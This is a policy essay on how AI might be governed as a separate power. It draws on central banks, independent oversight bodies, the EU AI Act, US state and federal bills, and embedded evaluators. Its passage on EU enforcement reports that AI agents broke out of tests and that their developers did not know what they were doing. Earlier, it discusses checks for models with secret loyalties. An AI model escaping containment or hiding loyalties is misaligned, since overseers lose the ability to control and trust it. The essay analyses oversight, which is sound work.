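Central banks show that a democracy can keep a major power out of politicians' day-to-day control. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to 14 years, and a president may remove them only for cause. In Britain, the government chooses the inflation target, and since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter.

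In a 1993 article, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that, among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen replied that countries with strong opponents of inflation tend to get both low inflation and independent banks, so independence may not be the cause. Independence also depends on politicians respecting it. In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, who went to court to keep her job.

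An AI authority would be harder to judge than a central bank because the public could not use a single number to tell whether it was doing well. The authority would have to weigh safety against access to useful models, a choice that elected politicians normally make.

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet offers a broader model in *The New Fourth Branch* (2021). He argues that some jobs need bodies outside the legislature, executive and courts because politicians have a conflict of interest. A governing party shouldn't run elections it hopes to win or investigate its own ministers for corruption, and the usual checks fail when the same party controls several branches. Electoral commissions, anti-corruption agencies and national auditors do these jobs instead.

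In South Africa, whose constitution lists several such bodies, the ombudsman's office found in 2014 that President Jacob Zuma had benefited from public spending on his private home. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that he had to comply with the office's findings, and he repaid some of the money. The office went from a strong check to a weak one under the next ombudsman, though its legal powers stayed the same. Parliament removed her for misconduct and incompetence in 2023.

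Tushnet's reasoning applies to AI because governments have a conflict of interest over it too. They buy models from the companies they regulate and may want those models to do things the public would want them to refuse, so they aren't neutral judges of which limits are reasonable. The American government, for example, punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use.

### Designs made for AI

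Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose dividing the regulation of AI on the model of American federalism, rather than giving it to a single central regulator. They fear that concentrating authority makes a system brittle, while dispersing it entirely leaves nobody able to deal with a shock. Central bodies could demand documents, bar AI from decisions such as criminal sentencing, and provide public computing so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. Communities could refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects, much as some can block a building project. Any authority given to AI would expire unless renewed.

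These checks mostly apply to the use of AI, because Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat the systems themselves as the actor to restrain. A town could refuse an AI welfare office, but its refusal wouldn't affect what the developer trains its next model to do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

Davidson and colleagues focus on the people who control AI. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let independent groups check the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, which tests alone might not reveal. They also want several independent groups, rather than one small group, to have access to the strongest models. They think governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure nobody commands enough of it to seize power.

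These safeguards come close to a separation of powers without creating a new branch. They work only if the people who carry them out are independent of the people they check. A reader on the forum LessWrong tentatively suggested that leaders worried about coups might install allies to supervise AI companies.

### What the current rules assume

The European Union's AI Act mostly treats AI as a product whose risk depends on its use, but its rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer however customers use the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

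Developers of very capable models must have outside experts test the models and must report serious incidents. On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' break-ins. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission learned of some from the press. She adds that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, a problem that a reporting duty alone can't solve.

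According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January, though officially it had only asked for information. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The act exempts research, and the agents were in tests when they broke out.

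American states have mostly relied on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It places the oversight office in the state's financial regulator, so New York is treating developers much as it treats banks. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead let state-approved private expert bodies certify models, and developers with a certificate would have a defense in some lawsuits. This approach assumes AI is a product that experts can certify as safe.

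The White House opposes many such laws. A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, now wants stricter state laws to survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Industry representatives want one national standard because different state laws are costly to follow (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That is a good argument if AI is an ordinary technique, but if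 control of AI is a separate power, having several governments able to check it is worth some extra cost.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, and so could press for an order against a company that had annoyed him. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced development until Congress created a federal agency for AI. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them or someone reintroduces them. Democrats will then hold the House by 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,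 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The White House Accord of September treats AI as a matter of company management. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Listed American companies have similar audit committees, but the law has required these since 2002. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not enforce its decision.

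### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than the Accord requires. In October it gave six employees of METR office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

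Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders with deep access can read the secret material and publish their conclusions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

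Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. The paper came out a month before the terms did, and METR's right to publish answers part of the objection. The rest still holds, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

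Even bank supervisors can fail. Federal Reserve staff found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

| Measure | What it treats AI as | Who can act on a violation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A product with unusually wide uses | European Commission | In force, with only information requests so far |
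| RAISE Act | A risky business, like banking | New York officials | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | A matter of company management | The company's board | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| Embedded evaluators | A risk that outsiders need to see from inside | Nobody, though METR can publish | Under way at Anthropic and starting at OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act | A possible cause of catastrophe | Commerce secretary | Bill in the House |
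| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A danger that needs its own agency | A new federal agency | Bill in both houses |

None of these measures would stop the head of an AI company from holding office, commanding forces or owning a television network. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to treating AI as a separate power, but its agency would be part of the government.

### Entrenchment, capture and public ownership

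Recognizing a power in law can make it permanent. In France before 1789, the clergy formed the First Estate, with its own courts, its own chamber in the Estates-General and exemption from most direct taxes. A council of licensed AI developers could acquire similar privileges, and a license that only large companies could afford would protect them from competitors. But the separation of church and state also recognizes religion as a power, in order to keep clergy from governing. An institution that checks AI developers without giving them seats is less likely to entrench them.

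Regulatory capture is harder to prevent by design. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to. The Atomic Energy Commission was a public body overseen by a congressional committee, and both ended up promoting the nuclear industry. Under the technique view, sector regulators face the same danger, but a captured medical regulator affects only medicine, while a captured AI regulator that covers every sector affects all of them. This is a reason to have several bodies with overlapping duties, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose, even though those bodies would sometimes contradict each other.

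The two classifications differ most in what they imply about public ownership. If AI is a technique, a state-owned developer is like a state-owned railway, and whether it is a good idea depends on how well the state runs it. If control of AI is a separate power, public ownership gives that power to people who already have an army and a police force. In 1946 public ownership kept the bomb out of private hands, but it also helped give presidents sole control over its use.

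A government can also influence AI companies without owning them. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November because of a scandal over his ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board had reversed itself by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. A separation of powers would have to restrict politicians' influence over AI companies as well as the companies' influence over politicians.

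### Measures that make sense either way

Several measures are worth having whether AI is a separate source of power or only a technique. Developers should report serious incidents, including those during internal testing, to a public authority, because victims need to know about them. Outside evaluators should be able to publish without permission, and a public body should choose them and fund their work through a fee on developers. American national banks already pay fees that fund their federal supervisor.

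A power to halt dangerous models also makes sense whether control of AI is a separate source of power or only a technique. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, though nobody thinks aircraft makers hold a separate kind of power. If control of AI is a separate power, the power to halt models should belong to a body that a president can't dismiss at will, and a court should review its decisions quickly. These safeguards would also protect an ordinary company from a vindictive minister, so they would have little downside if AI is only a technique.

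The same is true of several safeguards against coups. An army that buys AI from two suppliers can keep working if one fails or refuses. Guarding a model's weights protects a trade secret as well as the public. A welfare office that lets people appeal to a human official will correct some of its mistakes.

Barring AI executives from office or forcing Meta to sell its social networks would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technique. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which conditions should trigger an intervention. A legislature could do this for the strictest rules, for example by having them take effect if one developer stays more than a year ahead of rivals that spend as much. It would need to pass the law before any developer had such a lead, because that developer could block it much more easily.
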